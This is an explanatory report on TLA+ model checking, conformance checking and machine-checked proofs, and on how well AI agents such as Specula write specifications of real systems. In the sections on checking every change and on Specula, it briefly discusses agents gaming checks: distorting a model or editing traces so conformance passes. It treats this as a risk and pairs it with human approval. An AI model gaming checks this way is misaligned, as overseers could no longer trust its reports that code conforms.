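Lamport argues that writing a specification is worthwhile mainly because it makes the author think. In his view, engineers are attracted by the prospect of finding errors with a tool, and discover only later that they also understand their designs better. He estimates that 95% of code needs only a couple of sentences of prose rather than a formal specification. Concurrent and distributed programs are the main exceptions.

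Several of the industrial cases support this. The Cosmos DB engineers found their bug before they ran the checker. One Amazon specification exposed no bugs but cleared up important ambiguities in an algorithm's documentation. The notation also helps. *Intro to TLA+ for the LLM era* points out that the author must state what happens to every variable in every action. In the lease example, writing `UNCHANGED working` under `Expire` forces the author to notice that the client keeps working.

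Writing a specification also benefits the person who writes it. The engineer from the Azure DNS project later specified a client's system as an outside contractor. *A supposedly worthwhile contract I'll never do again* (2025) reports that the engineer came to understand the system better than anyone on the development team, then left and took most of that understanding along. The client still had the specification, but it was worth much less without the engineer.

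Careful thought is not enough to find such bugs, though. Rath had thought about DynamoDB's design thoroughly enough to write proofs, and still missed the 35-step bug. The Azure engineer had worried about the wrong parts of the design. TLC found both bugs by exhaustive search, and would have found them in the same specifications no matter who had written them.

AI can now do much of the work of writing a specification. Huang (2025), in *The AI Revolution in TLA+ Modeling*, reports that a colleague at Microsoft wrote their first production specification in five hours with AI help, while Huang's own first took a month without it. A comparison of two people is weak evidence, but AI probably does save time. Some of the time saved is time in which the engineer would have learned how the system behaves.

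This matters for oversight because a person who hasn't learned the system is less likely to notice what a specification leaves out. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes a polished specification that Claude wrote for etcd, a data store built on Raft. The specification passed TLC, but it mostly described the textbook protocol and reflected little of etcd's own code. Having a person describe the system in prose and an AI translate the description doesn't fully solve this problem, because prose can be ambiguous. Brooker (2025) traces a common bug in implementations of Paxos, another agreement protocol, to ambiguous English in *Paxos Made Simple*, Lamport's prose explanation of the protocol.

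It is probably best for people to write the properties and the list of things that can go wrong, and to let an AI write the rest. In the lease example, a person would write `OneWorker` and `Expire`, four lines in all. A clean result is meaningful only if those lines are right. The person should also be able to predict what TLC will report if someone deletes one of the other conditions, such as the rule that a client can take the lock only when it is free. Testing the prediction takes seconds, and a wrong one shows that the person doesn't yet understand the design well enough to approve it.

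## How can a specification be tied to the code that runs?

A model checker examines only the model, so a clean result doesn't apply to code that departs from the model. *Conformance* is agreement between a model and the code it describes. Engineers can check conformance by comparing recordings of real runs with the model, generating tests from the model, or running a simple executable model beside the code. These methods have found serious bugs in widely used systems, although one well-documented attempt failed. The main industrial trials all involved human-written code.

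Checking the ZooKeeper project's TLA+ model could not reveal one data-loss bug because the model combined steps that are separate in the code. ZooKeeper is a service that many distributed systems use to store shared settings. When a ZooKeeper server starts to follow a new leader, it records the number of the leader's term, saves any data it has missed and sends a reply. The model treated all this as one step. In the Java code, a different thread saves the data, so a server can crash after recording the term but before saving anything. Ouyang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*, split the step in the model to match the code. TLC then took 17 seconds to find a 21-step sequence that loses data.

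### Recordings, generated tests and reference models

In *trace validation*, engineers add statements to the code that log important events, run the system's tests, and check whether the model allows the recorded sequence of events, called a trace. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes tools that do this for Java programs, even if the log covers only some of the model's variables. The researchers found mismatches between model and code in every program they tried.

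In *model-based test generation*, the model checker lists paths through the model, and a program turns each path into a test that runs the same steps in the code and compares the results with the model's. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes using it at the database company MongoDB on code that merges conflicting edits to a list. In one test, the list is 1, 2, 3. One user changes the third item to 4 while another deletes the second. When the first user's change reaches the second user's copy, the third item has become the second, so the code has to adjust the position. Both copies should end up as 1, 4.

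An *executable reference model* is a short, simple program that gives the answers the real code should give. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes several for ShardStore, which stores customers' data on disk for Amazon S3. ShardStore finds data through a complicated index on disk, and the reference model of that index is an ordinary in-memory lookup table. A test runs the same random operations on both and compares the answers. Reclaiming disk space does nothing in the reference model, so if it makes ShardStore lose an item, the answers will differ when the test looks that item up.

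### One trace, line by line

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is a platform for services that keep tamper-proof records on several machines. Its agreement protocol is based on Raft. A leader copies log entries to its followers and stores a `matchIndex` for each follower, which is the index of the last entry confirmed to be on that follower. The leader uses these numbers to determine when a majority has an entry, and so when the entry is committed.

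*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) reports that the code and the model updated `matchIndex` differently. This is a simplified trace with invented entry numbers, for a leader and one follower, F.

| Line | Logged event | `matchIndex` for F in the log | `matchIndex` for F in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The leader sends entries 4 and 5 to F | 3 | 3 |
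| 2 | The leader receives F's acceptance of entries up to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | The leader receives an older refusal from F, which the network had delayed | 3 | 5 |

TLC looks for a model action that fits each line. Line 1 fits the action for sending entries, which doesn't change the number. Line 2 fits the action for an acceptance, which raises it to 5. Line 3 should fit the action for a refusal, but the number drops to 3 in the log, and a refusal in the model doesn't change it. No action fits, so TLC rejects the trace.

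The rejection could mean that the code has a bug, the model is too strict, or the log statement recorded the wrong value. Howard and colleagues changed one line of the model so that a refusal could lower the number, as it did in the code, and searched the model again. The search found a 34-state counterexample that broke one of the protocol's main safety properties. They turned it into a 150-line test by hand. The test confirmed that the error was in the code rather than the original model, because the real leader could wrongly move its commit point forward.

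Real traces rarely match the model this closely. CCF's code handled some messages in one step where the model used two, so Howard and colleagues had to let TLC combine the two model steps. Their logs also didn't record lost messages, so TLC had to allow for a loss before any step. A trace passes if TLC finds at least one path through the model that fits everything in the log.

### A model that accepts everything

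If the CCF team had fixed the mismatch by letting `matchIndex` take any value after any message, line 3 would have passed whatever value it recorded. A model that let every variable change in any way would accept every trace, including traces from broken code.

Model checking exposes such a model. If any change is possible, TLC quickly reaches a state in which two machines have committed different entries, and it reports a broken invariant. Checking only the invariants isn't enough either, because a model can satisfy them without matching the code. MongoDB's merge code must leave every copy of a list identical, and Davis and colleagues point out that a model could achieve this by emptying the list after every conflict. The actual code keeps 1 and 4 in the earlier example.

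Together, the two checks support this argument: if the model allows everything the code can do, and everything the model allows satisfies the invariants, then the code satisfies them too. The model can therefore allow somewhat more than the code can do without hiding bugs, as long as its invariants still hold. However, checking such a model can raise false alarms about behavior that the code can't produce.

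Pairing the two checks matters more when an AI writes the model, because an agent can pass trace validation by distorting the model to fit the recorded traces. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines them for this reason in a system whose agents write TLA+ models of existing code. Weak invariants would still let a bad model pass.

### What the trials cost and found

| System | Method | Effort | Result |
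|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB server | Trace validation | 10 weeks, two engineers | Abandoned |
| MongoDB Realm Sync | Generated tests | 4 weeks, one engineer | 4,913 tests, and one bug found while checking the model |
| CCF | Trace validation with model checking | About two engineer-months for trace validation | Six bugs |
| ShardStore | Reference models | 21 months of experts' time | 16 issues kept out of production |
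| ZooKeeper | Replaying model paths in the code | Months for the original models, then 40 to 66 hours for finer ones | Six bugs |

The MongoDB server trial failed partly because of locks. Each log entry needed a consistent snapshot of several variables protected by different locks, and taking those locks in the wrong order could cause a deadlock. Working around this took about a month.

The model also differed too much from the code. MongoDB's engineers had written it to study one part of the replication protocol, so it allowed only one leader at a time, but the real system can briefly have two. The team added or changed 252 of the model's 345 lines, which raised the time for a full check from 2 seconds to 14 minutes. They still checked traces from only six tests, and only one of those passed. They stopped because they expected the next model to take nearly as much work as the first.

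Trace validation did immediately catch a real flaw, in which a new server counted towards a majority before its copy of the data was durable. But the team already knew about that flaw, and the trace stopped matching the model after four of its roughly 2,700 events, leaving the rest unchecked. In *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025), one of the engineers still considers the method worthwhile, but would now make the model match the code from the start and log events that are easy to observe, such as network messages.

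Test generation suited Realm Sync, MongoDB's product for synchronizing mobile devices, because the merge code was a self-contained function of about 1,000 lines. The generated tests covered all 86 branches, compared with 18 for the handwritten tests and 79 for a fuzzer after about 8 million runs.

The one bug was an endless loop that could occur when one user swapped two items and another moved one. The engineer had written the model by translating the C++ code, bug included, and TLC crashed on it. All the generated tests passed. Tests generated from a translation can't expose an error the translation shares with the code, which is a serious limit if an AI produces the model by reading the code. The tests were still useful here for checking that a new version in another language gave the same results. MongoDB engineers have since used generated tests on the company's storage engine, with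 a new model.

Adding the log statements to CCF took about a day. Most of the two months went into extending TLC and working out whether each mismatch came from the model or the code. A second, simpler model, which covers what CCF's clients can observe, took about a week, and CCF's engineers did nearly all of that work.

Model checking alone found the first of the six CCF bugs, after 48 hours on a 128-core machine. Trace validation exposed another, in which a follower could delete entries that the system had already committed. This bug had been occurring in existing tests, but their assertions were too weak to detect it. Trace validation caught it because it compares the code with the model at every logged event, rather than only where someone wrote an assertion.

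ShardStore's reference models are 450 lines long, for about 44,000 lines of code, though the tests that use them add another 8,400. Two of the 16 issues were errors in the reference models. The tool also shortens failing tests automatically, in one case from 61 operations to 6, which makes them much easier to understand.

Ouyang, Huang and colleagues needed several rounds of comparison before their handwritten model of ZooKeeper matched the code (*Leveraging TLA+ Specifications to Improve the Reliability of the ZooKeeper Coordination Service*, 2023). An early version of the model assumed that a client was already connected when the leader handled its request, but in ZooKeeper a majority of servers must first confirm the connection.

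The later ZooKeeper project extended these models. Its tool picks random paths through a model and forces the real servers to follow them by controlling the threads and injecting crashes. It also replays each counterexample in the code to confirm that the bug is real. The older model could not reach five of the six bugs. The paper gives a total of 40 hours for the finer models, but its itemised figures add up to 66.

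Ouyang and colleagues also used the finer models to check four proposed fixes. Each fix still broke an invariant, and TLC found every violation within five minutes. The researchers then wrote a fix that passed, and the ZooKeeper project adopted it. Engineers could check AI-written fixes in the same way.

### When every recorded trace conforms

If every trace passes, the model allows those runs, but other runs may still depart from it. For CCF, model checking covered about 100 million states, while tests of the running code covered roughly 10,000 at most, so nobody had compared the model with the code in most of the states that TLC found safe.

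The log may also omit the variable that would reveal an error. If CCF's log had omitted `matchIndex`, line 3 of the trace would have passed, and the error would have gone undetected until it affected something the log did record. The MongoDB team avoided partial logs in 2020 for this reason, although Davis and colleagues later concluded that logging less might have made the work feasible with little loss.

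Replaying model paths in the code has a different limitation. The ZooKeeper tool can miss code behavior that the model doesn't include, and it tries only as many random paths as fit in a time limit, such as 30 minutes. Tests against reference models miss bugs in whatever they never reach. They missed one ShardStore bug because every test used such a large cache that the code for handling cache misses rarely ran. A reviewer found the bug. The ShardStore team also had no effective way to test crashes and concurrency together, a combination that matters a great deal for storage. Removing these gaps completely would require a proof about the code itself.

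### Checking every change

CCF's developers merge 16 changes a week on average, and AI agents could easily produce more. A team that wants its model to keep matching the code has to rerun the comparison on every change and update the log statements and the model when needed. It also needs new tests for new behaviour, because a trace can't include code that never ran. For this reason, ShardStore's team measures which code its tests reach.

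The checks must be fast enough to run routinely. Exhaustive model checking was too slow for CCF's automatic checks except under tight limits, so the team added a time-limited random search. ShardStore's engineers wrote their reference models in Rust, the same language as the product, and also use them as stand-ins for real components in ordinary tests. A developer who changes the code without updating the reference model will often break the build. Engineers with no background in formal methods now do most of the upkeep.

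AI could greatly reduce the work of this upkeep. MongoDB is optimistic that AI models could write the system models once a team has built the conformance tests. But someone must still decide what to do about each mismatch. Davis and colleagues chose among four responses: fix the code, change the model, avoid the behaviour in tests, or edit the trace until it fits. The last two leave the mismatch in place, and the MongoDB team sometimes used them because they were quicker. An agent told to make the check pass has the same options, so a person should approve any change it makes to the invariants, the log statements or the choice of tests.

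## Can AI agents write the specifications and run the model checker themselves?

With little human help, an AI agent can now write a specification of existing code, compare it with the code, run the model checker and reproduce the bugs it finds. The strongest evidence comes from Specula, a system that found 249 bugs in 48 open-source projects. AI models do far worse at writing specifications when they have little or no chance to test them against the code. None of the studies specifically targeted AI-written code.

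A common failure is for the agent to describe a famous protocol instead of the code. SIGOPS reports that Claude's specification of etcd, which passed the TLC model checker, was the one from the appendix of the Raft paper. Passing was therefore evidence about Raft, which experts had already studied closely, and not about etcd's code.

### Specifying eleven real systems

The same team built a benchmark, *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), to measure the problem. It gives AI models the source code of eleven systems and asks for a TLA+ model of each. The simplest is a spinlock, a lock whose waiting threads retry in a loop. The others include Raft in etcd and leader election in ZooKeeper. The benchmark scores each answer at four levels.

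1. Syntax: whether the TLA+ parser accepts it.
2. Running: how many of its actions TLC can carry out without an error.
3. Conformance: how many of the actions logged in the real code match the model under trace validation.
4. Invariants: how many of the properties that people wrote for the system hold in the model.

A specification must pass the syntax and running levels before the benchmark compares it with the code. For the spinlock, all four AI models in the 2025 tests reached this comparison and scored at least 80% on conformance. For etcd's Raft code, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached it, and its best attempt out of five scored 7.69%, which is consistent with one action out of 13. An agent that translated the code statement by statement scored twice as high.

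In these tests, the AI models had a lot of help. People had already picked out the 2,159 relevant lines of etcd, and the prompt listed the actions to include and the details to leave out. Making that list is much of the work of specifying the system.

Newer AI models do better but still fall well short. In a 2026 rerun reported by SIGOPS, they wrote near-perfect syntax but averaged only about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants. Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper, for example, mishandled the votes in leader election. Each ZooKeeper server keeps only the latest vote from every other server, but the specification kept the old votes too. If server A votes for B and then switches to C, both votes stay on record, so the specification can reach states that the real system never enters.

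The same specification also blocked a step that happens in every election. When a ZooKeeper server in round 1 gets a message from round 2, it moves to round 2 and then handles the message. The specification let a server handle a message only if it came from the server's own round or an earlier one. Blocking this step could hide real bugs, while the extra votes could cause false alarms.

AI models also had more trouble with liveness than with safety. In the 2025 tests, the models they wrote violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties. One cause was missing *fairness assumptions*, which state that a step that stays possible will eventually happen. Without one, TLC would report that a client in the lease example might never finish, because the model would allow it to wait forever.

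### Starting from a plain description

Engineers may also want an AI to write a specification before any code exists. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues tested 30 AI models on this task in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026). They collected 205 published specifications, used their comments as descriptions, and kept 26 for the test. They counted an answer as correct if TLC ran it and found no violation.

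Their headline result, 8.6% of answers correct, is an average over 25 models with downloadable weights, many of them small. Together these models passed 56 of 650 attempts. The best of them, a small version of DeepSeek R1, passed 14 of 26. GPT-5 passed 7 of 26, but with a prompt that gave it less guidance.

The 8.6% also comes from the most successful of four prompting methods. With the other three, none of the 25 AI models passed, mainly because of problems with the test setup (TLC couldn't find the files it needed, or its working directories clashed).

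*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger AI models on 100 specifications. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time but a correct specification only 16% of the time. The rate of correct specifications rose to 26% when the prompt included the names used in TLC's configuration file. Without those names, a specification could describe the system properly and still fail because it used a different name for a constant.

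In 300 attempts, three leading AI models produced 30 specifications that passed, but 18 of those passes meant very little. Nine of the specifications never left their starting state, and another nine checked only that each variable held the right kind of value, for example that a counter was a number. The other 12, or 4% of all attempts, moved beyond the starting state and checked a property of the resulting behavior.

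### Did the AI models remember the answers?

Few TLA+ specifications are public, so an AI model may have seen the ones in a benchmark during training. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing the names in 111 tasks with random ones. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 28% to 18%, which suggests it had memorised some answers.

Most of the drop came from the grading. In 78 of the tasks, TLC's configuration file required names that the description never mentioned. One file required a property called `TypeOK`, a common name in TLA+ that an AI model might guess. After the renaming, the file required `Octvcq`, which no AI model could guess.

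Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same answers by behaviour, using TLC to check whether each one allowed the same sequences of states as the original. They could do this for 90 of the tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 38.4% with the original names and 35.3% with the random ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 scored 10.9% with both sets of names.

Memory may still help, because the renaming kept the structure of each task and the names of known algorithms such as Paxos. The test also can't show what went wrong with etcd, because reproducing the published specification is correct in these tasks but was the mistake there.

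### How Specula works

Cheng and colleagues designed Specula assuming that an agent's first draft will contain errors. Specula guides a coding agent, such as Claude Code, through a fixed procedure.

1. The agent works out the system's invariants and must cite evidence for each, such as code, a bug report or an earlier change. For MongoDB, the textbook rule is that a majority of servers have every committed entry on disk. The agent found from the project's history that MongoDB can be set to commit an entry once a majority has it in memory, so it wrote a weaker rule to match.
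2. The agent writes a TLA+ model that includes whatever could affect an invariant. Papaya is a table of stored items that several threads can use at once, and it must never lose an item. The model for Papaya includes the status and contents of each slot but leaves out the formula that assigns items to slots.
3. The agent cuts this model down into smaller ones for particular scenarios. One scenario for etcd is an outdated leader answering a read with old data. For this, the agent switched off crashes and replaced the whole voting procedure with one step that picks a valid leader, so TLC had far fewer states to search.
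4. The agent adds log statements to the code, runs it and repairs the models until they accept the recorded traces. TLC also checks the repaired models against the invariants. For Kudu, a data store, one repair let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The model then accepted the trace, but a late message could erase committed entries, and TLC reported the violation.
5. TLC searches each small model breadth-first and then tries long random runs.
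6. For each violation, the agent writes a test that forces the real code through the same events, mostly by adding delays. The instructions forbid it to plant a faulty state or change the program's logic. If the test doesn't reproduce the violation, the agent looks for a mistake in the model or the invariant.

The agent had to correct its model for all 48 systems and its invariants for 36 of them. About 49% of the violations that reached the last step led to a correction of the model or an invariant, while 47.5% were bugs that the agent could reproduce. For SONiC, an operating system for network switches, the agent wrote an invariant that the two gateways of a link are never both on standby. TLC found four legitimate exceptions before the agent got the invariant right.

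### What Specula found, and at what cost

Of the 249 bugs, 207 were new and 42 were known but unfixed. When the paper came out, Cheng and colleagues had reported 89 bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. TLC found 200 of the 249 bugs, and the agent noticed the other 49 while reading and modelling the code. For the bugs that TLC found by breadth-first search, the median counterexample had nine steps, compared with 35 steps for the DynamoDB bug that TLC found for Amazon's engineers.

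Cheng and colleagues report no false positives, because the agent reproduced each reported bug in the real code. But a reproduced violation is a bug only if the invariant is right, and the agent wrote the invariants too. Confirmation by developers is better evidence, but developers have so far confirmed just over a quarter of the bugs. Four projects account for 46 of the 68 confirmations, including 15 for Autobahn, which is research software. Developers have confirmed none of the 15 bugs in MongoDB, although the researchers may not have reported them yet.

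Checking a system took a median of 3.7 hours and $57 in AI fees, and the most expensive check cost $168. For larger systems, these figures seem to be averages per module. Five of the systems had 19 modules in total, at an average of $51 per module, so each system cost about $190. That is still very little compared with the months that experts spent on the original ZooKeeper models.

Cheng and colleagues used those five systems to compare Specula with plainer agents and weaker AI models. Conformance is measured as in SysMoBench.

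| Agent | AI model | Conformance | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 2 |
| Claude Code with standard TLA+ tools | Claude Opus 4.8 | 75% | 3 |
| Specula | Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 62 |
| Specula | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 10 |
| Specula | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 0 |

Access to TLC and the other standard tools made little difference without the rest of the procedure. Specula's perfect conformance score is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure repairs each model until it passes the kind of test used to score it.

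The comparison also did not give the agents equal budgets, since Specula cost 5 to 37 times as much per module as Claude Code alone. Nobody tested how many bugs Claude Code would have found with the same money, for example by running many times on different parts of the code. Specula would probably still lead, because the gap of 62 to 2 is so large.

Specula cost about $16 per bug found with Opus 4.8 and about $59 with Sonnet 4.6, which was cheaper to run but found far fewer bugs. According to Specula's project page, it also finds noticeably fewer bugs with settings that make the AI model reason less.

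### Two bugs in a GCC barrier

The case closest to checking new code before a team accepts it involves libgomp. This library, part of the widely used compiler GCC, helps programs divide their work among threads. It provides *barriers*, points where each thread in a group waits until all the others have arrived. The developers asked Specula's team for help with model checking, and the team ran Specula on an unmerged patch that adds a faster barrier. Specula found one bug in the patch and another in an existing barrier.

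The bug in the patch affects cancellation, in which a program tells all the threads in a team to stop early. The barrier stores its round count and several status flags in a single number, and one of the flags marks a pending cancellation.

1. The program cancels the work, which sets the flag.
2. Some threads see the flag and stop.
3. The barrier moves to its next round. The new code rebuilds the number from the round count, which clears every flag, and then restores only one of the others.
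4. The remaining threads see no cancellation. To them the barrier has finished normally, and they carry on working.

The bug in the existing barrier is a deadlock that had been in GCC since 2021. It involves a task that a thread outside the team completes.

1. Every thread in the team reaches the barrier and goes to sleep.
2. The outside thread completes the task and wakes a thread in the team, because there is still work to do.
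3. The code that wakes the thread leaves out a call that marks work as pending.
4. The thread finds nothing marked as pending and goes back to sleep. The work is never done, so no thread can get past the barrier.

*openmp* (Yeung, 2021), a change to GCC's code, fixed a similar hang by adding this call for cases where completing a task makes new tasks ready to run. The deadlock that Specula found arises when a thread wakes because of older work, so the 2021 fix probably covered one way of waking a thread but missed this closely related one.

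Specula's agent reproduced the deadlock reliably by adding a carefully timed delay to the outside thread. The developer who wrote the patch confirmed both bugs and fixed the one in the patch. The run took about six hours of computing, and people spent another 1.5 hours reviewing and confirming the results.

A team could check AI-written patches the same way, but probably not all of them. The developers of Microsoft's CCF merge 16 changes a week, so spending 1.5 hours reviewing each one would take 24 hours a week. It makes more sense to check only changes to locks, barriers and protocols between machines, where mistakes are both likely and hard to see.

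### Why the results differ so much

The benchmark scores look hard to reconcile with 249 bugs, but the tests set different tasks and counted success differently.

| Test | What the AI started from | Chances to correct mistakes | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLA+-Bench | A short description | None | TLC finds no violation, using the original's settings | 16% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
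| SysMoBench, 2025 | Selected source code and a list of actions | Three rounds, for errors in syntax or running | Logged actions match the model | 7.69% for Claude Sonnet 4 on etcd |
| Specula | The whole project, with its bug reports and history | Repeated repairs against traces, invariants and the running code | The agent reproduces a bug | 249 bugs in 48 systems |

The most important difference is what counts as success. A specification loses benchmark marks for every part of the system it gets wrong, but to find a bug it only needs to be right about the steps that lead to that bug, and the test on the real code exposes most mistakes. Even in the 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues used imperfect AI-written models to reproduce known bugs in five systems. So low benchmark scores are no reason to doubt the bugs that Specula reproduced, but finding those bugs doesn't show that its specifications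 are complete.

The AI models differ too. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model in the 2025 tests, came out about a year before Opus 4.8. But the model can't explain the whole difference in results, since Claude Code alone found only 2 bugs, while Specula found 62 using the same model.

### An expert at Azure and a small trial on etcd

An engineer at Azure Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service, had found a bug in a similar way in 2025, with much older AI models and more human guidance. The engineer gave GitHub Copilot the name of a feature and the directory that contained its code. Copilot wrote a description of the design and a TLA+ specification with more than ten invariants. The most important invariant was exactly what the engineer had expected.

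The specification left out two protections against race conditions. One was a version tag on each record, which makes a write fail if someone else has changed the record in the meantime. The engineer noticed this was missing and told Copilot to look for it. TLC then found a violation, and the engineer asked Copilot to search the code's history. Copilot found the second protection it had missed, which was a lock.

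With both protections, the specification still had a race condition. A machine that had just stopped being the primary could delete something while the new primary was adding a reference to it. Reviews and extensive testing had missed this bug. The whole process took hours, but the engineer had ten years of experience with TLA+, and someone with less might not have noticed the missing version tag. The published account also doesn't mention reproducing the bug in the running code, which is the step that makes Specula's results easier to trust.

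An independent developer, Erdem (2026), tried a much smaller version on etcd. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* describes a tool that gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 source code and recorded traces, but no properties to check. In the bug it describes, a client renews its lease, then cancels it while the reply to the renewal is still in a queue. The client then reads the old reply, which shows the lease as still valid. A program that relies on this reply could act as if it still held a lock.

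The AI model wrote a specification and an invariant that rules out such outdated replies. TLC found a six-step violation of the invariant, and the run cost about 30 cents. The violation matches a bug report from April 2026, after the AI model's training data ends, so the AI model can't have memorised it.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Erdem already knew about the bug and wrote the trace-generating program to trigger it. The wrong reply was therefore already in the traces, and the AI model only had to recognise it. To check that the tool's instructions weren't giving the answer away, Erdem also gave Claude traces with meaningless event names and a neutral question, and Claude still found the problem. On a different program that Erdem believed to be correct, the tool explored 485,401 states and reported no violation. Erdem points out that one case doesn't establish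 a track record, and that a careful person would have spotted the bug in the same trace.

### When the agent finds nothing

A Specula run that finds no bugs is weak evidence that the code is correct, as it is with REINS, the agent that directs a thread scheduler. Specula found 62 bugs in five systems with Opus 4.8 but none with Haiku 4.5, so a clean report from a weak AI model is close to worthless. Nobody has measured how many bugs Specula misses, even with a strong model. Researchers could estimate this by running it on old versions of programs whose bugs have since been found, provided that the agent can't see the later fixes.

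Specula is likely to miss liveness bugs in particular, because 99.1% of the invariants its agents wrote are safety properties. It covers most liveness problems through TLC's deadlock check, but that check doesn't catch a system that keeps taking steps without ever finishing a request. Specula checked for that in only a few models small enough for TLC to search completely.

The results may also not carry over to new AI-written code. About two thirds of the 48 systems implement Raft, Paxos or related protocols for reaching agreement, whose main invariants have been public for years. The agents also relied heavily on each project's history, citing bug reports, proposed changes or security notices for 74% of the invariants. A new service has no such history. Its developers could supply the original instructions and design notes instead, but no published results seem to show how well that works.

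## Can AI-written code be proved correct under every interleaving?

Some small AI-written systems can be proved correct under every interleaving. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote seven distributed key-value stores, each with a proof that covers every order of messages and runs of any length. Larger protocols are harder to prove correct. In a recent benchmark of difficult properties from systems such as etcd and ZooKeeper, the best AI model proved fewer than half, and those proofs are about models of the systems rather than their code.

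A *machine-checked proof* is one that a small program, the checker, verifies step by step. The checker rejects any faulty step, so people have to trust the checker and the specification, but not the AI that wrote the proof.

### From one step to every run

Unlike most model checking, a proof can cover clusters of any size, because it deals with one step at a time. It relies on an *inductive invariant*, a condition that is true in every initial state and that every possible step keeps true.

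1. It holds in the starting state.
2. If it holds before a step, it also holds afterwards, whichever step the system takes.

The condition therefore holds after every step, however long the system runs. The argument doesn't depend on which thread or machine takes each step, so it covers every interleaving.

The hard part is usually finding such a condition. Raft, for example, divides time into numbered terms, and a server needs votes from a majority to lead a term. The property to prove, that no term has two leaders, is true of Raft but not inductive. Suppose that in a cluster of five, server A leads term 7 and server B is a candidate in term 7 with three recorded votes. The property holds because there is only one leader, but B can now become leader too, which would violate it. The real protocol never reaches that state, but the property alone doesn't rule it out.

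The proof needs a stronger invariant that also includes the facts that every leader has votes from a majority of servers and that each server votes for at most one candidate per term.

1. At the start there are no leaders and no votes, so both facts hold.
2. Every action preserves them. A server grants a vote only if it hasn't voted for another candidate in that term, and a candidate becomes leader only with a majority.
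3. Suppose A and B both lead term 7. Each has at least three votes, which makes six votes from five servers, so at least one server voted for both. That contradicts the second fact, so A and B must be the same server.

In a cluster of any size, two majorities always share a voter, because each contains more than half of the machines. The faulty rule described earlier, which let a machine lead with exactly half of the votes, passes model checking with three or five machines. An attempt to prove this rule correct would fail at step 3, because two halves of a four-machine cluster need not overlap.

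*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows a proof of this property that GPT-6 Astra wrote for a TLA+ model of etcd. The proof had to cover details that the short version leaves out. A vote may be in a message waiting to be sent, in a delivered message or in a candidate's tally. A server might also vote, crash, forget its vote and vote again. The agent's invariant covers votes in all three places and ties each delivered vote to the voter's record on disk, which survives a crash.

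### Permission to touch memory

Shared memory makes correctness harder to prove because another thread might change a value between any two steps. *Separation logic* handles this by giving each piece of memory a permission that a thread must hold while using it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Iris, the leading version of this logic for concurrent programs. Iris is a library for Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant that checks proofs with a small core program called the kernel.

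The shared counter shows how such a proof works. Two threads, A and B, each add 1, and a lock protects the counter. In the proof, the lock holds the permission to access the counter. A thread receives this permission when it takes the lock and returns it on release. The proof also uses two numbers, *a* and *b*, to track how much each thread has added so far. These numbers are *ghost state*, which means they exist only in the proof. Only thread A can change *a*, and only thread B can change *b*. Whenever the lock is free, the counter must equal *a* + *b*.

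1. Thread A takes the lock. It knows that the counter equals *a* + *b* and that *a* is 0.
2. It adds 1 to the counter. The equation is now false, but no other thread can use the counter, so this does no harm.
3. The proof raises *a* to 1, which makes the equation true again, and A releases the lock.

The same argument works for thread B. Once both have finished, *a* and *b* are both 1, so the counter is 2. The proof never lists the interleavings. If the programmer had forgotten the lock, neither thread would have permission to read the counter, and the proof would fail at the line that reads it.

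Verus allows similar reasoning about programs in Rust. Programmers write conditions and ghost code next to the ordinary code, and Verus turns them into formulas for an automatic solver. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works for low-level concurrent code. One part of the proof describes a protocol, such as a lock that either several readers or one writer can hold, as a state machine and shows that every transition preserves the invariants. Another part ties each atomic operation in the program, such as incrementing the reader count, to a transition of that state machine.

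Verus rejects a program that changes the count in a way the protocol forbids. The proof therefore also shows that the code follows the model, which trace validation can check only for recorded runs.

### Proofs about models

A proof in TLA+ has no such link, so a team that proves its model correct still needs a conformance check.

TLAPS-Bench, the source of the etcd proof, comes from the group that built Specula. The group collected 265 properties from 95 TLA+ specifications and tested AI models on 70 properties from 12 of those specifications. It had excluded most of the other properties because AI agents had already proved them, so the scores apply to the harder ones that remained. An agent gets the specification and the property and must find the invariant itself. It can use model checkers to test its ideas, but only an accepted proof or a valid counterexample counts.

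These results are for the two best AI models at their highest effort setting. A property counts as proved if at least one of three runs proved it.

| Specification | Properties | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLASH, a protocol for processor caches | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| PirateShip, an agreement protocol | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| etcd's Raft | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| HashiCorp's Raft | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAddressing, a hash table | 5 | 5 | 2 |
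| ZooKeeper (two models) | 18 | 0 | 3 |
| Five others | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 31 | 30 |

FLASH keeps copies of the same data consistent across several processors' caches. It accounts for nearly half of the properties Sol proved, and Sol proved only 16 of the other 55. The FLASH results include eight liveness properties, such as that a pending message eventually arrives, and their proofs rely on fairness assumptions.

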